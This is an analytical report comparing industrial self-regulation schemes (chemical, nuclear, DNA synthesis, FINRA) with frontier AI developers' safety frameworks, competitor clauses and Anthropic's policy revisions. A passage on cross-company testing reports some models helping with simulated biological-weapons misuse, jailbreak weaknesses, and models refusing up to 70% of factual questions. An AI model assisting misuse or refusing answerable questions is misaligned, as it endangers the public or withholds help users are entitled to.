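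A company can rarely gain by secretly breaking a compatibility standard, because incompatibility is hard to hide and usually makes the product less useful. It may well gain by secretly breaking a safety standard. The record of standards bodies is therefore good evidence that rival companies can agree on a common document, but not that they would follow one about safety.

Simcoe studied compatibility standards partly because they largely avoid the problems of monitoring and enforcement. He suggests that conflict over codes of conduct and certification programmes may appear in other ways, such as poor compliance or competing standards. Quick agreement on an AI safety standard could therefore mean that the companies have similar interests, or that none of them expects the standard to restrict what it does.

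Some parts of an AI safety standard would work like compatibility standards. If regulators and outside testers all used one report format or one interface for running tests, each developer would have a reason to conform, because using a different one would create extra work. But a developer could use the common interface to test a weakened version of its model, or fill in the common report with results from a careless test.

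Large customers can provide some of the missing pressure to adopt a standard. Farrell and Simcoe give the example of Walmart, which helped to standardise radio tags for tracking goods by committing to one specification. A government could similarly refuse to buy any model that hadn't passed a particular test. This would give developers a commercial reason to comply even if their rivals didn't. Private buyers would probably care most about risks to themselves, such as leaks of their data, so a bank, for example, has little reason to pay extra for a model that is harder for strangers to use in making a weapon.

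Companies may also agree on a standard by leaving out the difficult parts. Committees often add "vendor specific options" or settle for a framework that covers only the points on which members can compromise. This can be a sensible first step for a compatibility standard, because engineers can often build a converter for the remaining differences. But a safety standard written this way may omit the most important part, such as which biological evaluation a company must run.

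### Formal standards for AI

Formal standards bodies have made more progress on how organisations should manage AI than on how to test frontier models. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint committee on AI. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in December 2023. It covers matters such as who in an organisation is responsible for AI, how risks are assessed and how the organisation reviews its own work. A developer can obtain a certificate for following it, as Anthropic did in January 2025. The certificate concerns the company's management system and doesn't establish that a particular model is safe.

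CEN and CENELEC, two bodies whose members are national standards organisations, are developing AI standards for Europe. In May 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards to support the EU's AI Act by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted emergency measures intended to make the main standards available by the end of 2026. Small groups of experts would finish the most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in the consultation vote could skip the usual final vote. Later that month, a draft on quality management became the first of these standards to reach public consultation.

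Even if they had been finished on time, these standards would not have addressed most of the safety problem posed by frontier models. The Commission requested them for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, not for judging whether a general-purpose model could help someone make a biological weapon. By the end of 2025, neither the European bodies nor the ISO and IEC committee had published a standard method for testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities, or a threshold for when such models need extra safeguards.

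Commercial conflict was only one possible cause of the European delay. The Commission made its request before legislators had settled the text of the Act, so the committees began work on requirements that could still change. They also couldn't simply adopt the existing international standards, because those mostly help an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, whereas the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. Many volunteers from different countries then had to agree on the wording. Nobody has separated these causes as Simcoe did for the IETF, so it's unclear how much of the delay came from companies protecting their interests.

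The European standards also carry more legal weight than an IETF recommendation. Once the Commission formally recognises one, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. This gives companies more reason both to follow the standard and to fight over what it requires.

The EU used a different procedure for general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted a code of practice, with comments from about a thousand participants. They published it in July 2025, less than ten months after the process began. The experts listened to companies but didn't need their consensus to finish the text. That probably made the work faster, though the code is less detailed than a technical standard. It requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate those models and reduce serious risks, but it gives developers considerable freedom to choose the tests.

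## Voluntary safety codes in other industries

Safety codes that industries write for themselves are closer to what AI developers are attempting than standards for modems or internet protocols are, because a company can save money by breaking a safety code without its customers noticing. Jennifer Nash found that American trade associations imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government thought lacked self-control, couldn't be trusted or were inherently unsafe. Chemical companies, nuclear operators, gene-synthesis companies and stockbrokers have all regulated themselves to some degree, with very different results.

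### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the reputation of every chemical company, since most people didn't distinguish one from another. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, a programme that its members ratified in 1989 and that all of them had to take part in.

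*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Its six codes set out more than 100 management practices, covering pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport, customers' use of the products and relations with neighbours. The codes required companies to have certain procedures but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. A board member of the industry association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

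King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

American law already required plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox added up each plant's reported releases of 246 chemicals, weighted so that one pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They then compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry that year.

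Members' emissions, measured this way, improved more slowly than non-members'. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but they found no sign that it helped. Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, and the improvement sped up after 1990, but members improved no faster than they had before the programme began. Looking only at members' falling emissions would have made Responsible Care appear to work.

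The American Chemistry Council still publishes its results without comparing members with similar non-members. Its *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reports that members had cut sulphur oxide emissions per unit of output by 39% since 2017 and hazardous air pollutants by 6%. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of these cuts is due to the programme.

### Who joins, and why

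Comparing members with non-members can also mislead, because companies choose whether to join. If safe companies join to advertise their record, members will look better than non-members even if the code does nothing. Members will look worse, even if the code helps, when companies with poor safety records join to hide them. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses this second problem, called adverse selection, as one of the main challenges for self-regulation.

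King and Lenox found some evidence of it. Companies that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to be members, and so were companies in dirtier branches. But large and well-known companies were also more likely to join, presumably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. King and Lenox also point out that members may have reported their emissions more carefully.

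Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. They looked for something that would make a company more likely to join without directly changing pollution at the plant they were studying. Their working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local politics force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company. A plant in Louisiana then enters the programme for reasons unrelated to Louisiana, so any later change in its pollution is more likely to come from membership. The method assumes that cleaning up one plant doesn't make it much easier to clean up another.

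In data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, joining the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside it. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so joining seems to have set a plant back by about four years.

Companies may have polluted more after joining because membership protected them from outside pressure. King and Lenox call this a smoke screen, since a careless company is harder to identify when it displays the same logo as a careful one. There is also evidence that members faced fewer planned inspections by the government's workplace safety agency.

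Responsible Care may have improved the chemical industry's reputation more than it reduced air pollution. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that accidents at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major industry crisis, but less once the programme existed. If AI developers are also mainly worried about their shared reputation, they could ease that worry with a code that changes little else.

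### When outside audits became compulsory

From 2005 the association required independent auditors to certify every member. Two studies found no clear improvement, although certification should have made it harder to join and do nothing. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, comparing the change in members' emissions after certification with the change at other chemical plants, and found no statistically discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

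One likely reason is that the auditors checked management systems. According to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's 2013 draft of the emissions study, a company had to show it had processes for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but the certificate did not require any particular level of emissions. The ISO certificate that Anthropic obtained in 2025 has the same limitation.

The audits may also have come too late to make much difference. Laws and regulations covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002, so by then non-members had to do most of what the codes required. The two studies are therefore weak evidence against outside audits in general, though they do suggest that adding an auditor to a vague code isn't enough.

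### Nuclear operators and their inspectors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the country has joined. They had reason to fear one another's mistakes, since another serious accident anywhere might have closed all their plants. In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, named after this predicament, Joseph Rees considered the industry's self-regulation a surprising success.

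INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes its plant evaluations. About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people visits each plant, including experienced staff from other utilities. They watch operators handle simulated emergencies, examine maintenance and engineering, and assess whether managers put safety first. The team then meets the company's chief executive and privately gives the plant a rating from 1 (excellent) to 5 (safety margin substantially reduced). The next team checks whether the company fixed the problems. INPO now also monitors plants between visits, and its members can compare their data with the rest of the industry's, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

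INPO keeps its reports confidential, but the industry's collective insurance company may read them. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, the insurer considers a plant's rating when setting its insurance costs. INPO can also suspend a member, which would make it harder for that company to get insurance, but it had never needed to do so by 2007.

The other is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can close a plant. INPO encourages plants to show the NRC their results and must make sure they report any defect that the law requires them to. King and Lenox mention two cases in which INPO gave the agency its own assessment of a plant. In one, the NRC ordered a shutdown.

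INPO's figures show a large improvement. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' total radiation dose had fallen to a seventh of its earlier level.

People in the nuclear industry tend to credit chief executives for the success of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), Michael Morris, who chaired a utility with nuclear and coal plants, calls their involvement "the key to the success of INPO". Chief executives had to attend meetings about the evaluations, and Morris said he always knew more about his nuclear reactors than about some of his coal plants. The article plays down the role of federal authority and penalties.

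The chemical industry's experience suggests that explanation is incomplete. Its association also relied on meetings and embarrassment, but its members graded themselves, so a chief executive could avoid embarrassment by submitting a generous report. INPO's grades came from people who had spent days in the plant and knew how to run one. Peer pressure probably works much better when the peers have reliable information.

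Inspections can't be the whole explanation either, since a company could ignore an embarrassing report that had no consequences. King and Lenox cite Rees's comparison of the two industries, in which he called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". He also noted that the nuclear industry had fewer companies and that government regulation limited competition between them. A utility that spent more on safety was therefore less likely to lose customers to one that spent less. There are even fewer frontier AI developers, but they compete much harder.

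Nobody can measure how much each part of the system contributed, because the utilities adopted it together and left no comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this problem is typical of concentrated industries. It would also apply to an AI safety body that every leading developer joined at once. Some of the improvement might have happened without the system, since a reactor earns nothing during an unexpected shutdown.

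Even this system missed problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO had been promoting safety there for more than twenty years, and it concluded that weaknesses in the plant's safety culture had contributed to the damage.

### Screening orders for DNA

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order and ship it to laboratories. Most orders are for ordinary research, but a customer could try to buy the genes of a dangerous virus. In 2009, five of these companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol for screening orders.

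Under the protocol, a member compares each gene a customer orders with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the gene matches one, an expert reviews the order and may ask what the customer wants it for. Members also check who their customers are, refuse orders they can't justify, keep records for years and report suspicious requests to the authorities.

The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity, but that doesn't mean the protocol would stop 80% of the people who want to misuse DNA. A customer refused by one member can go to a company outside the consortium, which never agreed to the protocol. For most of the consortium's history, no American law required such a company to screen, and the protocol gives members no way to block the sale. The protocol stops careless or poorly informed buyers and may help the police,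 but a determined buyer only has to find one supplier that doesn't screen.

Following the protocol also puts members at a disadvantage, which grows the more carefully they screen. Experts have to review false alarms, and legitimate customers may resent the delay. A non-member avoids both problems and can charge less or deliver faster.

Neither membership nor a written policy guarantees that a supplier's screening system will catch the orders it is meant to stop. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested 38 suppliers by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, each harmless on its own, and 36 suppliers sent the DNA.

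A large customer could shift the advantage back to companies that screen. In 2024 the US government announced that researchers with federal funding would have to buy from suppliers that followed its screening rules. In May 2025 the White House ordered officials to revise or replace those rules. A rule like this would bring customers to companies that screen, but those companies would have little reason to invest in better screening if they expected the rule to disappear.

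### FINRA and the power to exclude

The leading American AI companies have reportedly modelled their planned standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees more than 3,000 US securities firms. FINRA is private and funded by its members, but membership is mostly compulsory. A firm that wants to trade securities for the public must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, and in nearly all cases must also join FINRA.

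FINRA writes rules for its members, examines their books and tests their staff before they may deal with customers. It can demand documents and fine, suspend or expel a firm. It can also bar an individual from working for any member, which usually ends that person's career in the business. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million.

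The SEC supervises FINRA. It must approve most of FINRA's rules before they take effect, and it can change them. It also inspects FINRA. A firm that loses a disciplinary case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably couldn't use a fast-track procedure to expel a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private body with the power to close a business may therefore need a government agency to oversee it, for legal as well as practical reasons.

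Congress authorised self-regulatory bodies for brokers in 1938, but membership of FINRA's predecessor did not become compulsory until 1983. Before then, firms could stay out if they accepted direct regulation by the SEC. Gene-synthesis companies that stay out of their industry's consortium have usually not faced government supervision instead.

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) had legal power over its members but still protected them. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz showed that dealers in many leading Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. The SEC censured the NASD in 1996 for failing to act against the dealers. The NASD's members coordinated well, but on a convention that suited them. Outside researchers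 had to expose the practice using public data, and a government agency had to deal with it.

The AI companies reportedly intend to set up their body without government oversight. If they do, it would be organized like FINRA but lack the oversight that gives FINRA most of its power.

### What the stronger schemes have in common

| | Who checks members | What a violator risks | Can a company stay outside? |
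|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | The members themselves | Embarrassment | Yes |
| Responsible Care since 2005 | Outside auditors of management systems | Losing its certificate and membership | Yes |
| INPO | Visiting experts, including peers | Dearer insurance, action by the NRC | Not in practice |
| Gene-synthesis consortium | Mostly the members themselves | Losing its membership and good name | Yes |
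| FINRA | FINRA's examiners, with the SEC above them | Fines, or expulsion from the business | No |

A shared reputation helps explain why companies write a safety code, but is less useful for explaining whether they follow it. In both the chemical and nuclear industries, an accident at one company hurt the others. But each chemical company still gained by letting the others repair the industry's image, whereas a nuclear operator that did so faced pressure from inspectors, an insurer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

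Exclusion matters only if a company loses something valuable by leaving. A nuclear operator would struggle to stay in business without insurance, and most brokers couldn't operate without FINRA membership, but a chemical company could leave its trade association and keep making chemicals. INPO never had to suspend anyone, so the threat of exclusion can work without being carried out, but only if a bank, an insurer, a big customer or a government backs it.

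Breaches also have to be visible to someone who can respond, and that person has to monitor the right risks. The oil company BP reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. In the same decade, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and in 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. In *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), the US government's commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill blamed BP for concentrating on workers' everyday injuries and neglecting the hazards that cause disasters. AI developers could make a similar mistake by counting how often their models refuse harmful requests while giving little attention to rarer, more serious failures.

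The commission concluded that the offshore industry needed effective government oversight to reduce its risks enough, but that oversight alone wouldn't suffice. In the Tuck School of Business paper *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King reached a similar view of self-regulation in general. He found that effective programmes rely on pressure from governments or campaign groups, check compliance impartially and give members a forum for changing the rules.

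### The accidents that Responsible Care seems to have prevented

*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), however, found that membership in the same chemical programme reduced accidents by 2.99 a year for every 100 plants, or 69.3%. It covered the same years as their work on pollution, mostly before the programme had outside audits. A code without inspectors or expulsions shouldn't have had so large an effect if those were always necessary.

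The size of the effect is doubtful. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The larger estimate assumes that regulators' pressure over pollution made companies more likely to join but didn't affect accidents in any other way. That could be wrong, because a company under pressure to stop leaks might also maintain its pipes and valves better. Both methods point to fewer accidents among members, although the same economists found that members polluted more.

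The most plausible explanation is that an accident hurts the company that has it, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. An explosion can destroy a plant, injure its workers and stop production for months, so a manager who learned a better safety procedure at an association meeting had good reason to use it. It probably also helped that a company can't easily hide an explosion. Members' existing reasons to prevent accidents would also explain why compulsory audits didn't noticeably reduce them later.

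A voluntary code may therefore work without much enforcement when companies learn from it how to protect themselves. The chemical industry's record on pollution is the more relevant precedent for AI safeguards that mainly protect people outside the company.

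## What AI developers' published safety frameworks show

AI developers have no common safety code, but since 2023 most of the leading ones have published their own safety frameworks and revised them several times. Each new version shows rivals which tests and safeguards the company now favours, and rivals can then see which models it releases. The frameworks are easier to compare with companies' conduct than any other repeated signals in the industry.

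### From the White House to Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing models before release with some help from outsiders, protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and reporting publicly on what their models could do. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The commitments did not require any company to decide when a model would be too dangerous to release.

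Anthropic addressed that question two months later in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The idea, which came from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, is that a developer states in advance what protections a model would need if it had certain capabilities, and holds the model back if those protections aren't ready. OpenAI (2023) published its own version, the Preparedness Framework, that December. Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024.

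Four days later, at the Seoul summit, sixteen companies made a similar promise. They would publish a framework by February 2025, define which risks they considered intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. This was a new promise for thirteen of them, since METR counts only three that already had detailed policies. Twenty companies eventually made the promise, but by December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR could find published policies from only twelve, even though writing a document was the easiest part.

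### What the policies have in common

METR's comparison from December 2025 shows how many of the twelve policies contained each of nine elements.

| Element | Policies that contain it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
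| Timing of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that draws out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

The companies agreed most on the least restrictive elements. All twelve explained how they might change their policies, but four didn't say what would make them stop developing a model, and five didn't commit to testing thoroughly enough to find a model's full capabilities. METR recorded only whether a policy included an element, so two companies could both count as having thresholds even if one set them far higher.

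The twelve frameworks covered fairly similar dangers. Eleven included biological or chemical weapons, though only six included the automation of AI research. Revisions haven't always made the lists more alike. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, arguing that it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm. Five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

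### One threshold in three policies

All three leading companies have a threshold for models that could help fairly unskilled people make biological weapons. The table compares the wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (effective July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, as METR quotes it.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
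|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| How much help | "significantly help" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Compared with what | Not stated for this threshold | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
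| To do what | Create or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | Create a known threat | Develop, prepare or carry out an attack |
| Which weapons | Chemical and biological | Chemical and biological | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |

The first row is close to a shared standard, but the differences in the other rows would matter in a borderline case. For example, a model that helped a graduate grow a pathogen but not spread it might cross OpenAI's threshold and not Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's threshold requires a different kind of evidence because it is based on expected harm. A laboratory trial can show whether novices do better with a model than without it, but it can't measure how many people would attempt an attack or how often they would succeed, and expected harm also depends on both.

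The baseline in the third row affects whether the thresholds loosen over time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare a new model with a world before such models existed. If they compared it with what rivals had already released, each release would make the next one appear to add little risk. Google DeepMind had no such baseline in the wording that the Frontier Model Forum compared in May 2025, so in this respect it has moved towards OpenAI.

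The policies differ more at the next level up, where a model could help experts create new weapons. OpenAI's policy is to "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards. Anthropic says it will apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on detecting such threats. It recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including security at roughly the fourth level of RAND's five-level scale, which rates how capable a thief a company can resist.

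### How the wording changed between versions

Anthropic has published more versions of its safety policy than its main rivals, so its policy is the best evidence of how repetition affects a commitment. Anthropic (2026) lists four ways in which the company fell short of the first version, a disclosure few companies make. One set of evaluations was three days late, some lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and others didn't establish the safety margin that the policy required. The company also changed a set of test tasks without updating the policy, which it thought was ambiguous on the point. Anthropic judged that none of these shortfalls posed more than minimal risk.

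Anthropic also changed its safety framework. The October 2024 version lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six and replaced the numerical safety margin with a general requirement to estimate how capabilities would grow. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. In May 2025 it narrowed the range of thieves its stricter security standard had to protect against, excluding all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it applied that standard to a model for the first time.

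Anthropic had reasons for each change. For instance, few employees could steal a model, and Anthropic thought that people seeking biological weapons were more likely to get help by tricking a deployed model than by stealing one. But the changes mostly replaced rules that an outsider could check with judgements that only the company could make. This resembles the shrinking "bushel" in Rosenstock's account of signals, where the word stays the same while the amount changes. It also makes the policy harder to copy. A rival can adopt a sixfold margin, but it would have to decide for itself what counts as "a strong argument" that a model is safe. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different views of what good risk assessment requires.

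By contrast, Google DeepMind recently raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding measures against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 version. The company also introduced earlier thresholds so that it would assess and reduce some risks before they became critical. Anthropic strengthened its oversight in April 2026 by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, the power to request external reviews of the company's risk reports and approve who conducts them.

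### Measuring what companies did

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and three colleagues turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all sixteen companies on what each had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest, 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

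These scores show that rivals couldn't tell from public evidence whether most companies had kept this promise, two years after companies began making it. A low score doesn't prove that a company broke the promise, because undisclosed safeguards earned no points and companies have good reason to keep security measures private. But as in the repeated games described earlier, companies have little reason to keep a promise when they can't check whether others are keeping theirs.

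The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks independent experts to grade developers on a wider range of practices. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, received some form of D. No company did better than a D on its plans for preventing a catastrophic loss of control. The institute chooses what to measure and, as a campaigning organisation, has reason to choose demanding criteria, so the gap between the top three and the rest is more informative than the grades themselves. That gap suggests that any convergence has been limited to those three.

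Companies also differ in what they tell the public about each model. They usually publish test results in a system card or model card, a document that accompanies a release. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 ran to about 120 pages. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available that March without a card and published a short one some weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without one, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card in August.

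Even thorough model cards are hard to compare. METR reports that Anthropic assessed Claude 3.7 Sonnet with trials involving novices, tests of whether the model could automate acquiring a pathogen, and a public set of laboratory questions. OpenAI tests whether its models can provide sensitive information at each of five stages, from having the idea to releasing the biological agent. Because the tests differ, a reader with both sets of results still can't tell which model would help a novice more.

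The strongest evidence of convergence in conduct comes from mid-2025, when three rival developers responded to similar capabilities within about ten weeks by adding protections that mainly benefit the public. On 22 May Anthropic turned on stricter protections against biological misuse for Claude Opus 4, although it hadn't established that the model crossed its threshold for requiring them. OpenAI took the same precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July. In early August Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for its threshold, and described additional safeguards.

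This is better than one would expect from the chemical industry's record on pollution. But the safeguards barely affected ordinary customers, and none of the companies had to give up a release. It is also unclear how much the companies were responding to one another, since their models reached similar capabilities at about the same time and each company had already written down what it would do.

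OpenAI's conduct at its highest threshold is harder to judge. Its April 2025 framework left the safeguards for "Critical" models to be specified later, and OpenAI expected to update the document before it had such a model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still in progress. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* cited the existing framework in announcing that the company's model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and described the stronger safeguards this required. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. OpenAI did strengthen its protections, but nobody could have predicted from its published framework what they would be, so the framework is a poor guide for a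 rival trying to match OpenAI's conduct.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models. Each company relaxed some of its usual external safeguards for the other's tests, and both published their findings on the same day in August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models on most tests. Two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were much more willing to help with simulated misuse, including work on biological weapons. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models were good at keeping to their priorities when instructions conflicted, but did less well than o3 in some tests of resistance to jailbreaks. In one test of factual accuracy, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models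 answered more and made more mistakes.

That last result shows why the companies might still disagree about a common test. Anthropic's models do better under a scoring rule that penalises wrong answers, and OpenAI's do better under one that penalises refusals. As in the evaluation-suite game, each company could honestly argue for the rule that favours its own models.

The exercise did show that rivals can run their tests on each other's models and publish unflattering results. In GovAI's 2023 survey, allowing rivals' researchers to examine a model before release was one of the least popular practices. In this exercise, the companies tested models that were already released, so the findings could not delay a launch, and neither company had promised to act on what the other found. They published the results despite some friction between them. About a month earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn OpenAI's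 general access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms, though it said it would still allow safety testing.

### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without comparable ones. Anthropic had a narrow version from the start, saying in 2023 that it could imagine loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the clause to cover any developer that passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, but would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. In February 2025 Google DeepMind added that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

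OpenAI's clause is dated 15 April 2025. It applies if another developer creates or releases a model with High or Critical capabilities "without instituting comparable safeguards to the ones we have committed to". If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". It sets itself three conditions:

- The change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
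- OpenAI publicly acknowledges that it is making the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to validate this.

Fortune (2025) reported that the update divided safety experts, some of whom praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any use of the clause since then.

A less conspicuous passage in the same framework may matter more often. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning rivals' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The three conditions don't apply to this decision, so a rival's careless release could influence it without any public announcement.

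Between October 2024 and April 2025, three competitors reserved the right to consider how lax the others' safety practices were. The frameworks converged on paper here too, and more precisely than in much of their text on tests. Mengesha welcomes the conditional form of Anthropic's clause because it makes clear how the company would respond to others, but points out that in substance the clause relaxes a commitment.

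### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

In October 2024, Anthropic still described its policy as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new policy lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever others do in one column, and what it thinks the whole industry should do in another. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, some of the industry recommendations used to be Anthropic's own commitments. Anthropic now writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

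Anthropic still commits, on its own, to maintaining its existing protections against biological and chemical misuse, publishing regular risk reports and obtaining outside review of some of them. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals". It recommends a more demanding standard for all frontier developers, under which each would make a strong argument that its models won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic's reason for not committing to this standard alone is that if it paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

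An appendix to the February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes when rivals' conduct would require Anthropic to do more. These commitments were the same in July.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits itself to |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead, and no rival will soon have a comparable model | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it keeps a significant lead |
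| All rivals at that level have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does |
| A rival has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| At least one close rival lacks strong safety measures, or the evidence is unclear | Nothing beyond its own plan |

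The last row is not in Anthropic's table. It is the case that the other rows leave uncovered.

The first two rows also apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that seem to have helped double the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain. A model's ability to help a novice make a biological weapon would not trigger either commitment to delay. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and that November it delayed a training run although its policy did not require it to.

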